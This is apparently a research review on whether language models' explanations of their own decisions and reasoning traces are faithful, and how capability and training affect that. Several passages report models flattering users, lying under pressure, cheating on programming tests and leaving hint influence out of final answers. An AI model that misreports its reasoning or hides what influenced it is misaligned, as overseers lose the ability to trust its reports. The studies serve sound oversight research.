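Research on the bias blind spot, people's tendency to think themselves less biased than others, bears more directly on intelligence. In 2012, the psychologists West, Meserve and Stanovich gave people short descriptions of biases, such as ignoring how common something is when judging how likely it is, and asked them to rate how prone they and an average person were to each. The researchers also measured how well and how willingly the participants reasoned, using tests, questionnaires and self-reported scores on the SAT, a US college admission exam.

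Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) recount in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* that people who scored higher on these measures had larger blind spots. West and colleagues found that the size of the blind spot was generally unrelated to performance on tasks that measured the biases themselves, so these people's confidence that they were less biased than others was generally unjustified.

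Later results make it doubtful that intelligence enlarges the bias blind spot. A 2015 study by Scopelliti and colleagues found that the blind spot was unrelated to verbal SAT scores, and that people with higher mathematics scores tended to have a slightly smaller one. This study and the earlier one covered different kinds of bias, and both used self-reported exam scores.

The blind spot may also be weaker evidence about self-observation than it seems. Mandel and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,057 people and 18 biases. In the first, participants rated bias on a seven-point scale, giving themselves 4.20 on average and the average respondent 4.73. But they had just read that people in general show these biases, and they had good reason to apply this to an average person but less reason to apply it to themselves. About 74% put other people above the middle of the scale, while only half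 put themselves there. Of the three explanations the researchers tested, this effect of the wording had the most support.

These studies provide no good evidence that intelligence removes the blind spot, and only weak evidence that it makes the blind spot worse. They also concern how people compare themselves with others, which is different from knowing why they made a particular choice.

### Why the step from people to models is an analogy

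The experiments show that people can explain themselves fluently without observing what their minds did. There is some reason to expect the same of language models, because they learned from text by people who explain themselves this way. A model that has learned common theories about why people buy stockings could use them to explain its own choices, as the shoppers did.

But models differ from the shoppers in relevant ways. A model keeps its stored activations while the conversation remains intact, whereas a person's memory of deciding may fade within seconds. Developers can also train a model on thousands of examples of its own behaviour, as *Looking Inward* did. They can rerun a model with one detail changed and show it the result, but psychologists cannot return a shopper to the moment before the choice. Differences in exam scores between people are also weak evidence of what happens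 across successive generations of models, which can differ in size, design and training.

The resemblance could also count against the sceptics. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* concedes that models might become good at imitating people by becoming like them, and so might acquire something like human introspection. The essay calls this very speculative, but the claim that models have copied human confabulation also needs evidence from models.

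### How much of the argument survives

Sarkar's claim that self-explanation is impossible rests on a false premise. Attention lets a model use stored results from its earlier computation, as the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues showed. Sarkar is right that a model can't look up its weights or training data, but a useful explanation doesn't need to mention them. He himself notes that people rarely explain their behaviour in terms of neurons, and that good explanations can describe what would have happened in other circumstances. A faithful account of the loan decision could do that.

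A more modest version of the argument still holds, which is that a model can have access to its earlier processing without using it when it explains itself. The grammar study by Song and colleagues fits this version, as does the experiment by Rubin and colleagues on OLMo 3 32B, at least early in the model's training.

By the end of basic training, though, OLMo could usually tell which sentence the researchers had disturbed. So ordinary training can teach a model some self-observation, which weakens the sceptics' claim that there is little reason why it would. The result is still partly consistent with their essay, in which they allow that noticing unexpected activations might help a model with its other tasks, and expect any resulting skill to be narrow. A model that can find a disturbed sentence may still not know why it turned down a loan.

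### What the argument predicts

If the modest version is right, models' self-explanations should gain plausibility faster than accuracy as the models improve. Early evidence is mixed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models explain a decision by editing the input so that their own prediction would change. Larger models succeeded more often (correlation 0.87), and their edits also matched the reasons people gave more closely. Accuracy and plausibility rose together, which counts against the prediction.

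*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured whether a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Among six Qwen 3 models, larger models gave more helpful explanations, but there was no clear trend among proprietary models. The paper suggests that helpfulness is no longer linked to size once a model passes a modest level of capability.

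Explanations can improve on both measures without self-observation. The women who read the job application were accurate about what shaped their judgments of intelligence because the plausible causes happened to be the real ones. If larger models decide more as people do, the reasons a person would give will more often be the models' real reasons too. A larger model may also be better at editing a text so that any competent reader, including the model itself, would change their verdict.

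The two views lead to different predictions when the real cause is something nobody would guess, such as the position of a pair of stockings on a table. If capability brings self-observation, stronger models should name such causes more often, and identify them better than an outsider who sees the same input. The sceptics expect stronger models to give more convincing reasons that still omit the real cause.

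## The view that training, not intelligence, decides accuracy

According to a third view, a model's self-reports become accurate when training checks them against the facts about the model, and extra capability without such checks barely changes their accuracy. People who hold this view agree with the sceptics that ordinary training seldom makes such checks, but they think developers can fix this.

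*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) counted how often 14 models reported a tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person knows a word but can't produce it. The counts ranged from 4 for Gemma 3 27B to 1,468 for the much smaller Mistral 7B, while a count based on the models' behaviour ranged only from 132 to 521. Models in the same family reported in a similar style regardless of size. Both results fit the view that post-training sets the style of reporting, but a comparison of finished models can't separate the effect of post-training from those of other differences between families.

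A better test changes the training without changing the model's general ability. Several groups have run such tests since 2025. The tests differ mainly in where they get the facts used to check the model's reports.

### Models that report randomly chosen preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, created the facts themselves. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary agents. Macbeth always chose between two condos, for example, and Thor between two refrigerators. The options in each kind of choice differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each agent, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and +100, and the agent preferred the option with the higher score:

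score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Here each a is an attribute's value on a common scale, and each w is that attribute's weight. The models received 50 of each agent's choices but never the weights.

The weights were random, so the models couldn't rely on the kind of common-sense guessing that Nisbett and Wilson found in people. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them, even though common sense suggests that buyers like them. The models also reported their weights and made their choices in separate conversations, so they couldn't work out their preferences by rereading their choices.

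Plunkett and colleagues used 50 new choices per agent to estimate the weights each model had learned. These closely matched the random weights (correlations of 0.84 and 0.87). The researchers then asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. As a control, they put the same questions to the original models, which had not learned the preferences. Finally, they trained the models on the correct weights for half of the agents, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

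| Correlation of reported weights with the weights used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random preferences, reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Random preferences, before training in self-report | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random preferences, after training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained preferences, before training in self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained preferences, after training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

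For comparison, the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues could find for people reporting their own weights was about 0.80.

The last two rows show results for 100 new agents whose preferences had not been trained into the models. The gain carried over, but it is harder to interpret because these preferences were not random. A model choosing a cereal for Jean Valjean relies on its own ideas about what he would like, and common sense can help it guess what those ideas are. The training may partly have taught the models to turn such guesses into numbers more consistently. Plunkett and colleagues also tested only decisions that involve weighing attributes, so their results don't show whether the training would help with other kinds of self-explanation.

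### Whether a stronger model can explain a weaker one better

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, went further inside the model. They ran standard interpretability experiments and used the results as the correct answers for training. The models learned three tasks:

- Describing features. Given a pattern in the activations, the model says what kind of text produces it, such as city names.
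- Predicting the effect of a swap. The researchers replace some of the activations for "Paris is the capital of" with those for "Rome is the capital of", and the model says whether and how the output changes.
- Predicting the effect of a hint. The model says whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a line such as "Hint: B" were missing, and what the new answer would be.

Without training, Qwen3-8B got 5% of the swap questions and 9% of the hint questions completely right. Training raised these scores to 64% and 83%. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same facts about Qwen, reached only 54% and 58%.

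Li and colleagues used the feature task to compare a model with a stronger one. An AI judge scored explanations of Llama 3.1 8B's features out of 100. The 8B model's own explanations scored 76, and those from Llama 3.1 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters, scored 64. Part of this gap arose because the two models' activations have different sizes. When the researchers first trained a layer to convert one into the other, the larger model's score rose to 74. On descriptions of whole activations, which the training had not covered, the larger model still trailed by 34 to 50.

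This is good evidence that capability can't replace access to the right activations. It is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the older Llama 3 8B, a close relative, scored 77 on the same features, as well as Llama 3.1 8B did itself. Song and colleagues raised this problem of similarity between models. Learning self-explanation took few examples, though. With 0.8% of the training examples, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% of its final score from the judge, while Qwen explaining Llama reached 35% of its own, lower final score.

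### How explanations keep up with a changing model

Training a model to explain itself also changes how it behaves. Suppose Qwen answers A when a question includes a hint and B when it doesn't. The correct explanation is that its answer would change to B without the hint. After some training on that explanation, the model may answer B either way, which would make the explanation false.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied what happens if nobody updates the explanations. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour while penalising it for drifting away from that behaviour:

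loss = explanation error + λ × KL(original behaviour ‖ current behaviour)

The penalty reduced the drift but didn't eliminate it. The researchers then looked at the cases in which the old and new behaviour called for different explanations. Although the model had trained only on explanations of the old behaviour, its explanations matched its new behaviour in 79% of these cases for exam questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% for refusals of requests. Without the penalty, the model drifted further and its explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. A fresh copy of Qwen trained to explain the new behaviour did worse than the changed model, so the new behaviour wasn't simply easier to explain.

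Guo and colleagues call this effect introspective coupling and propose that it occurs only if the training explanations stay similar enough to what the model currently does. In one experiment, they kept regenerating the explanations so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour and the rest were wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70% matched and collapsed at 60% or below.

A model can learn to explain its own behaviour from explanations of another model's. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen only on explanations of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour, while keeping Qwen's behaviour close to the original. Qwen's explanations still matched its own behaviour better than they matched Llama's. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 88% when it was trained on explanations of Qwen's behaviour.

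Developers cannot yet rely on this condition as a rule. The correct explanations for Qwen and Llama agree on 53% of examples, below the 70% threshold, yet coupling occurred. Faster training made the model drift further from its explanations, which should have weakened the effect, but the effect grew stronger. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that other factors must matter.

The experiment shows that training can greatly improve a model's self-explanations without making it more intelligent. Before training, Qwen3-8B gave correct explanations only 14–18% of the time, even with worked examples in the prompt. A version trained on explanations of the hint questions alongside ordinary chats scored 72.3% on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, compared with 73.0% for the original. Its score on school mathematics fell by less than two points.

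### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Hints and invented preferences are convenient for testing explanations because researchers already know what caused the model's behaviour. A user who asks why a model wrote a strange piece of code has no such list of possible causes. *Would this change your answer?* describes CHIVE, an automated system that searches for causes in ordinary conversations. It samples many of a model's responses to a prompt, and an investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out something unexpected. The investigating model then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour recurs.

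In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. The misleading parameter names caused this mistake. When the investigator changed them to "a" and "b", it appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into yes-or-no questions and trained Qwen3-8B and the far larger Qwen3.5-397B to answer them about themselves. The training carried over to a different set of prompts that an automated tool had written to provoke bad behaviour, and to planted hints, which the training had not targeted. Before training, Qwen3-8B always claimed that a user's opinion had changed its moral verdict. After training, it made this claim in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and 9% of those where it hadn't. It did worse on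 exam questions with planted cues, where the rates were 83% and 53%.

On the new conversations, both models became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. That is a large improvement, but it gives little evidence that either model drew on information that a strong outside model lacks. The researchers also tried a penalty for drifting, like the one Guo and colleagues used. It kept Qwen3-8B's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged but did not make its answers more accurate.

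Open questions, such as "Why did you do that?", gave weaker results. After training on full explanations, the 397B model identified the influence of a hint with 68% accuracy, up from 59%, but the 8B model didn't improve. On other behaviour, the trained explanations helped weak models predict what the explained model would do but misled strong ones, because the explanations included confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

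Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found similar limits when they trained a model's reasoning traces. They added cues to questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours one answer. A second model then read the trace and predicted what the first would answer without the cue, and training rewarded traces that led to correct predictions. On one set of logic problems, the second model identified 87% of cue-driven answers after training, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. In one trace, the trained model concluded that eating a husband's last doughnut was wrong, noted that the user thought otherwise, and wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view.

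The skill reached new cues of the same kind but not cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect. Hase and Potts scored both with the G-mean:

G-mean = √(hit rate × (1 − false-alarm rate))

It rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. Training improved predictions by about two percentage points on more varied changes to the questions. A developer who trains a model on one kind of explanation can't assume that other kinds will improve too.

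### Training models to confess

In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained a model to confess its own misbehaviour. This training targets concealment, a different fault from the one most of the experiments above examine. Rewarding confession can make a model more honest about violations it has detected, but it doesn't help the model report those it hasn't. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) similarly argues that a model's self-knowledge limits its honest reports, and adds that confession training covers only one kind of report.

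Its own method trains a separate "observer" role within Qwen3.6-27B. The observer shares the assistant's weights and stored activations, but developers can reward it only for accuracy, not for being helpful or agreeable. It learned to predict how the assistant would respond and to work out hidden instructions, such as an order to talk like a pirate, from the assistant's responses.

The researchers then tested it on kinds of misbehaviour absent from its training, such as flattering users, lying under pressure and cheating on programming tests. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour as more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

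| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained observer | 0.907 |
| Same training applied to the assistant itself | 0.877 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| A more capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |
| Larger outside models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The paper takes the last row as evidence of privileged access, since the larger models had the same training but not the same activations. But the gap exaggerates the advantage, because an outside model without this training scored 0.828, so the training seems to have lowered the other two models' scores. The observer leads the best outsider by 0.08. This lead also varies by test. The observer did best at detecting flattery but was slightly behind another method at detecting lies under pressure.

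General honesty training closed much of the gap between the untrained assistant and the observer. What looks like poor self-knowledge may therefore partly be a tendency not to admit things, though honesty training could also have improved the model's judgement of the transcript.

### Memorised descriptions and misleading correlations

A trained report can be accurate without coming from self-observation. While learning Macbeth's choices, GPT-4o may have separately learned that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings. It could then repeat that fact without examining what drives the choice. Plunkett and colleagues accept that this could explain their results, and say they did not test whether the models were introspecting.

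In *Looking Inward*, the model's self-predictions tended to match its behaviour even after that behaviour changed, which is evidence against the model reciting a memorised description of itself. Guo and colleagues found stronger evidence using nonsense exam questions about things like "sorvian crystal". They trained Qwen to answer these questions, but never to explain those answers. Its explanations of how a hint affected it were still right 90.5% of the time, and 79.8% of the time on further nonsense questions it had never seen. A model without the nonsense training explained these answers with only chance accuracy.

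Memorised explanations can't account for this, but self-simulation might, since a model can answer the question while ignoring the hint. Self-simulation may not help when the model can't identify the cause it would need to ignore.

A model can also base its report on something that merely correlates with the right answer. Li warns that trivial rules can produce many correct explanations. In "Paris is the capital of", anybody can see that "Paris" matters more than "the", so a model that learns to point this out may have learned nothing about itself. *Knowing Without Naming* shows how such a correlation could arise for failures. Signals from inside a model helped predict which words it would fail to produce, but the average failure rate of five other models on the same word predicted these failures better than any classifier that used the model's activations. A model trained to predict its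 own failures could therefore score well by learning which words are hard for models in general, but it would be wrong about words that are hard only for it.

Comparing a model with an outsider trained on the same facts helps detect this, but the results conflict. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B had a clear self-advantage on hint questions. *Would this change your answer?* tested the same two models on more varied questions and found no such advantage. It suggests that the advantage may be fragile, or that a model must first learn its own general habits, which takes more data when the questions vary more.

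A more direct check is to test for what Lindsey calls grounding by changing the model's internal state. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) does this for reports of disturbed activations. Guo and colleagues did something similar for explanations by copying activations from one exam question into another. In the trained model, the copies that shifted its answer also shifted its explanation (correlation 0.89). The correlation was 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty and 0.20 before training. This suggests that training led the model to explain its answer using some of the same internal processes that produced it. The evidence is less clear for the answer the model would give without the hint, where the link held in only one direction.

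### Whether the same training works better on larger models

The training view and the capability view could both be right if a more capable model learns more from the same training. Hase and Potts tested this with three Qwen3 models on exam questions with cues that the training had not included. Before training, the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, and the largest, with 235 billion, both had a G-mean of 35%. After training, the smallest reached 61% and the largest 70%.

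The model with 235 billion parameters wasn't clearly better than the one with 30 billion, so the gain did not keep growing with size. The 30B model more often reported that a cue had influenced its answer, both when it had and when it hadn't. Three models from one family, tested on one kind of question, can't establish a general trend.

The results for open-ended explanations in *Would this change your answer?* also suggest that size matters, since only the 397B model improved at naming hints. But the comparison doesn't isolate size, because a stronger model investigated the 8B model's behaviour while the 397B model investigated its own. On yes-or-no questions, the larger model rarely answered yes. Even after training, it did so in only 11% of the cases in which a user's opinion had changed its verdict, with no false alarms. It could rank likely cases above unlikely ones better than this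 figure suggests.

Other results show little effect of size. After training, GPT-4o mini reported its random preferences as accurately as GPT-4o, and Guo and colleagues found introspective coupling in models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Some skills may not need a large model. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites work in which Rivera and Africa trained smaller models to detect changes to their activations. The best evidence for combining the two views therefore still comes from Hase and Potts's experiment, in which a model nearly 60 times larger than the small one started no better but gained nine points more from training.

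## Do explanations of decisions become more faithful as models improve?

Most people use models as released, without training them further to explain themselves. The explanations such models write for users generally become more faithful between very small models and medium-sized ones, but the trend is weak or absent among the strongest models. Results for reasoning traces conflict, partly because some researchers test whether a trace describes what caused an answer, while others test whether the trace itself caused the answer.

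### One word that changed an answer

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, ran a counterfactual test on 75 models from 13 families. In this test, researchers change one thing in the input, see whether the output changes, and check whether the explanation fits the result. The open models had between 500 million and 72 billion parameters. Every model answered questions from three datasets about everyday situations. In the first, the model decides whether a short text implies a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. In the second, it answers common-sense questions with five options, and in the third, it picks which of two sentences defies common sense.

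The researchers inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question and gave the model the new version in a fresh conversation. Random insertions often produce strange sentences, so the researchers kept only the 5% that another model rated most natural, and tested 20,000 of these per dataset. An explanation passed if it mentioned an inserted word that had changed the answer.

One text described an older man sweeping the ground and another person entering a building, and Qwen2.5-72B had to judge whether the man was outdoors. It gave a probability of 99.8% to the answer that the text leaves this open, and explained that he might be sweeping inside a building. When the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", the model gave 93.8% to the answer that he was outdoors, and explained that sweeping the ground implies this. The man was sweeping the ground in both versions, so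 sweeping can't explain why the answer changed. The explanation didn't mention "greyish", the only word that differed.

The same model did better with a text about a teacher telling her students to be quiet in a museum. The statement was that she wanted her class to enjoy a field trip. When the researchers changed "enjoy" to "exultantly enjoy", the model changed its answer from "leaves it open" to "contradicts" and cited the exultant enjoyment as the reason.

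### Why an explanation shouldn't score well by mentioning everything

Siegel and colleagues treat an explanation as a guess about which inserted words mattered. Two rates describe how good the guesses are:

- The true positive rate is the share of words that changed the answer which the explanation mentions.
- The false positive rate is the share of words that did not change the answer which the explanation mentions anyway.

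An earlier test by Atanasova and colleagues measured only the true positive rate. A model can score 100% on it by repeating the whole question as its explanation. In the sweeping example, that explanation would contain "greyish", but also "green", "red" and "dark blue", so a reader couldn't tell which word had mattered.

One remedy is to measure the correlation between a word's effect and whether the explanation mentions it, so that repeating every word no longer improves the score. But the correlation depends on how often the inserted words matter, and they rarely do. In the dataset of sentences that defy common sense, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. Suppose a model's explanations mention 50% of the words that matter and 5% of those that don't. If half of all insertions matter, the correlation is 0.50. If only 1.4% matter, it drops to 0.23, even though the model explains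 itself just as well. Shorter explanations also tend to score better when few insertions matter, because most of the extra inserted words that a longer explanation mentions didn't matter.

The researchers' measure, F-AUROC, avoids both problems. They asked each model for explanations under five instructions about length, which ranged from "very concise" to "very comprehensive" and included one that left the length open. Each instruction gives a point on a graph of the true positive rate against the false positive rate. F-AUROC is the area under the outline of these points, together with the points for mentioning nothing and mentioning everything. If a model's short explanations mention 50% of the words that matter and 20% of those that don't, and its long ones mention 80% and 50%, its F-AUROC is about 0.70. A model that always repeats the question gets 0.5, the lowest possible score, and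 one that mentions all the words that matter and no others gets 1.

Within each model family, larger models scored higher on F-AUROC. Every measure of faithfulness in the study also rose with accuracy on the questions, and F-AUROC followed accuracy most closely. Post-training let users choose the length of explanations, but it didn't clearly make explanations better at separating the words that mattered from the rest.

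This is good evidence that explanations improve with capability on ordinary questions, but Siegel and colleagues doubt that the finding extends to harder cases. On a common-sense question, an accurate model probably decides for the reasons people would expect, so a plausible explanation will usually be faithful too. The finding may not hold when a model's real reason is something people would disapprove of, such as a bias against an applicant. The scoring is also crude, since an explanation gets credit for containing the word even if it doesn't present it as a reason.

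### Whether an explanation helps predict the next decision

A faithful explanation of one decision should help a reader predict similar ones. If a model says it suspected heart disease because of a patient's age, it should be less likely to suspect it in a younger patient with the same symptoms. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which Siegel also worked on, uses this idea to test 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets. The subjects include heart disease, diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. Most pairs come from real records and differ in one or two details, so the changes are more natural than inserting a random adjective.

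For each pair, a second model acted as the predictor. It saw both cases and the first model's answer to one of them. It then predicted the first model's answer to the other case, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers used five predictor models and averaged the results into a score called normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

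If the predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the explanations have removed 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, so NSG is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. If the predictors had started at 90%, a gain of 3.3 points would give the same score. The score is zero if the explanations don't help and negative if they mislead the predictors.

All 18 models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%. The raw gains in accuracy were smaller, between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Most models cannot reach 100% because they sometimes give different answers to the same question. Even a predictor that always chose Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would score only 77.8%. The model's explanations scored 35.6%, so inconsistent answers account for only part of the gap from 100%.

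NSG varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas across all models. In one dilemma, doing nothing would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to do nothing, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

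The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if, after reading it, all five predictors are wrong about the second case. The table compares a lighter and a stronger model from each family.

| Family | Lighter model | Highly misleading | Stronger model | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B | 15.1% | 32B | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 1B | 12.9% | 27B | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 nano | 8.4% | GPT-5.2 | 7.7% |
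| Claude 4.5 | Haiku | 8.8% | Opus | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 | Flash | 5.8% | Pro | 7.8% |

The two tiny open models misled the predictors about twice as often as larger models in the same families. Among the other models, greater capability brought no steady improvement. GPT-5.2 did about as well as Qwen3-32B, and Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Flash. The NSG scores follow the same pattern, trending upward in Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 but showing no clear trend among the proprietary models. Higher reasoning settings brought only limited gains.

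Any sensible explanation might help the predictors, regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the outside model was stronger.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* presents this as evidence that models have some privileged self-knowledge. If they do, it adds little. The gap was widest in the GPT-5 family, where the models' own explanations scored 35.9% and explanations from other models scored 31.7%, nearly nine tenths as much. Those other models all came from different families, so the comparison can't rule out that a very similar model, of the kind Song and colleagues used, would have done as well as the model itself.

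### Whether a model can find an edit that changes its answer

A model can also explain a decision by showing what would have reversed it. Madsen and colleagues asked models to edit a text so that their answer would change, then gave the edited text to the same model in a new session. In their example, Llama 2 70B rejected a job candidate with a biology degree. When asked for a small edit that would change its answer, it replaced the degree with one in computer science. It accepted the candidate in the new session, so the explanation passed the test. Results for the five models they tested in 2024 varied with the task and the kind of explanation. Llama 2 70B reliably produced such edits for film reviews but not for the other three tasks.

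In September 2026, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* reported a much clearer trend from a similar test of ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each doubling in size roughly doubled the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At that rate, if a model succeeded half the time, one twice its size would succeed about two thirds of the time, and one four times its size about four fifths. In a separate calculation, each doubling added about 12 percentage points to the success rate on average.

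Most of that gain came among the smaller models. On film reviews, Llama's success rate rose from 4% with 1 billion parameters to 90% with 8 billion, then stayed at 89% with 70 billion. On each of the study's two tasks, Qwen's model with 72 billion parameters did about as well as its model with 32 billion. The only large improvement among the bigger models was Llama's on the second task, judging whether one text implies another, where its success rate rose from 63% with 8 billion parameters to 88% with 70 billion.

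The smallest models may have failed because they couldn't do the editing, even if they could identify the reasons for their decisions. To turn a review from negative to positive, a model has to follow the instruction and write a coherent new version, which models with 1 billion parameters often can't do. The study also shows that an explanation can become more plausible without becoming more faithful. When the researchers asked models to list the words behind their answer before editing the text, the edits moved closer to the reasons that people had marked, but didn't change the models' answers more consistently.

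Some comparisons do not favor larger models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that Parcalabescu and Frank found mixed trends with size, and that Matton and colleagues found larger models less faithful. Parcalabescu and Frank compared the parts of the input that shaped a model's answer with the parts that shaped its explanation. Matton and colleagues changed whole concepts in a question, rather than inserting words, and found models less faithful on ethical issues, which fits the low scores for moral dilemmas.

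### Whether larger models need their reasoning traces

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a 175-billion-parameter model's answers depend on its reasoning trace by altering the trace. In one problem, 30% of an invented people, the Huhulians, own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2% of all Huhulians have at least four. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the trace and let the model continue. It arrived at 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%, so in this case the answer clearly depended on the trace.

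Having the trace changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems like this one, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Replacing whole traces with rows of dots brought no gain in accuracy, and having another model reword the traces barely reduced it. So where traces helped, the benefit came from their content, not from extra computing time or information hidden in the exact choice of words.

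Lanham and colleagues compared models ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters using a simpler measure, how often a model's answer changes when it writes a reasoning trace first. On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, models relied less on their traces as they got larger and as the sums got easier. A large model can often answer directly, so its trace may have no effect on its answer. The researchers suggested that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model than the best one available.

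That advice depends on treating an unnecessary trace as unfaithful, but the researchers themselves note that a trace can be accurate even if the model had already settled on its answer. The measure also penalizes models simply for being accurate. The largest model got 96% of the easier science questions right, both with and without a trace. Each question has only one right answer, so the model's two answers had to agree at least 92% of the time, however much it relied on the trace.

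*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the comparison with three families of open models. It confirmed part of the pattern, finding that Llama 2 models relied less on their traces as they grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters. But some very small models also seemed to ignore their traces, for a different reason. They couldn't do the task and tended to pick the same letter, such as A, whatever the question was.

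To correct for this habit, the researchers shuffled the answer options and counted how often a model picked the same letter as before. They divided the rate of unchanged answers by the rate of repeated letters. Accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the corrected measure, compared with 2.5% for the original. A model doesn't misdescribe its reasoning just because it gets more answers right. Bentham and colleagues conclude that the measure is a poor guide to faithfulness.

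### Whether traces mention what influenced the answer

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the content of the trace instead. Young gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open models trained to reason at length before answering. Each question came first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint reported a Stanford professor's opinion, another claimed that the model had chosen the wrong option in an earlier conversation, and a third offered an answer from a stolen key. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint's influence.

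Across the 12 models, 69.7% of the traces acknowledged the hint, with rates for single models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The number of active parameters, meaning those the network uses for each token, accounted for only 7% of this variation (R² = 0.07). QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think are the same size but acknowledged hints in 56.3% and 81.0% of cases. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale has as many active parameters as the older DeepSeek-R1 but acknowledged hints more often, in 89.9% of cases compared with 74.8%. Young concludes that training matters more than size.

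The flat trend with size isn't evidence against the capability view, because size is the wrong measure of capability. Young also recorded each model's accuracy without hints, which ranged from 67.7% to 90.9%. Across the 12 models, that accuracy has a correlation of about 0.69 with the rate of acknowledgment, though Young doesn't report this calculation. Accuracy therefore accounts for nearly half the variation in acknowledgment, while size accounts for almost none. Twelve models are too few to settle the matter, and better training could have raised both accuracy and acknowledgment.

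The exact percentages deserve little weight. A second method of judging the same traces gave an overall rate of 82.6%. Chen and colleagues had earlier reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1, about half of what Young found, and Young attributes the gap partly to having worded the hints more explicitly. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, with models acknowledging the stolen key in 79.4% of cases, the professor in 53.9% and the supposed earlier answer in 35.5%.

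A user who reads only the final answer is much less likely to see the hint mentioned. A keyword search found references to it in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this as suppression, but the models may have left out the hint simply because the instructions asked them to select an answer and didn't ask what had influenced them.

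### Whether training predicts faithfulness better than size

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested how much the answer depends on the trace. They removed one sentence at a time from the traces of 16 recent models and counted how often the answer changed, a rate they call necessity. The table shows necessity for two of their six tasks.

| Model | Judging film reviews | School mathematics |
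|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B | 39.8% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70B | 35.6% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| Grok-4, non-reasoning mode | 7.2% | 6.5% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4% | 15.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3% | 10.9% |
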